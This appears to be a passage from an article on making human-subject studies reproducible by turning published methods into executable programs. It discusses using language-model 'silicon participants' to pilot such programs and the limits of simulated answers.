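Written descriptions of a study leave gaps even when the team shares its materials. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a published study into a program. A language model extracts the materials and procedure from the paper and its supplements, and flags anything missing or contradictory. After a researcher corrects and approves the resulting description, the tool writes code that presents information and questions and determines what comes next. Language models playing the part of people, called "silicon participants", can then take the study.

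Twelve social scientists tried the tool, each on a study they already knew. All finished, and they reviewed 98 flagged problems in total, about eight per study. This suggests that published methods are often hard to follow exactly, although some of the flags may have been the software's mistakes. The trial tested whether researchers could use the tool, not whether two teams running the same program on real people would get the same result.

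A study written as a program specifies its wording, order and branching, so a second team doesn't have to guess them. However, the program can't preserve a commercial chatbot used in the study.

Simulated participants are useful for finding faults before a study begins. One of Paskov's interviewees suggested using AI agents in pilot studies, where they could reveal confusing instructions or a task that participants can cheat on. But Paskov's team and Liu, Shang and colleagues say that simulations can't replace research on people. Simulated answers change with the model, the invented personality, the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. In Vaccaro's test of anchoring, such choices could reverse the result.

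When a study of AI's effects uses one language model to argue against a conspiracy theory and another to play the believer, it measures how one model responds to another. The second model may also reproduce the published result because its training data included accounts of the original experiment. A thousand such runs could match that result even if it is wrong about people.
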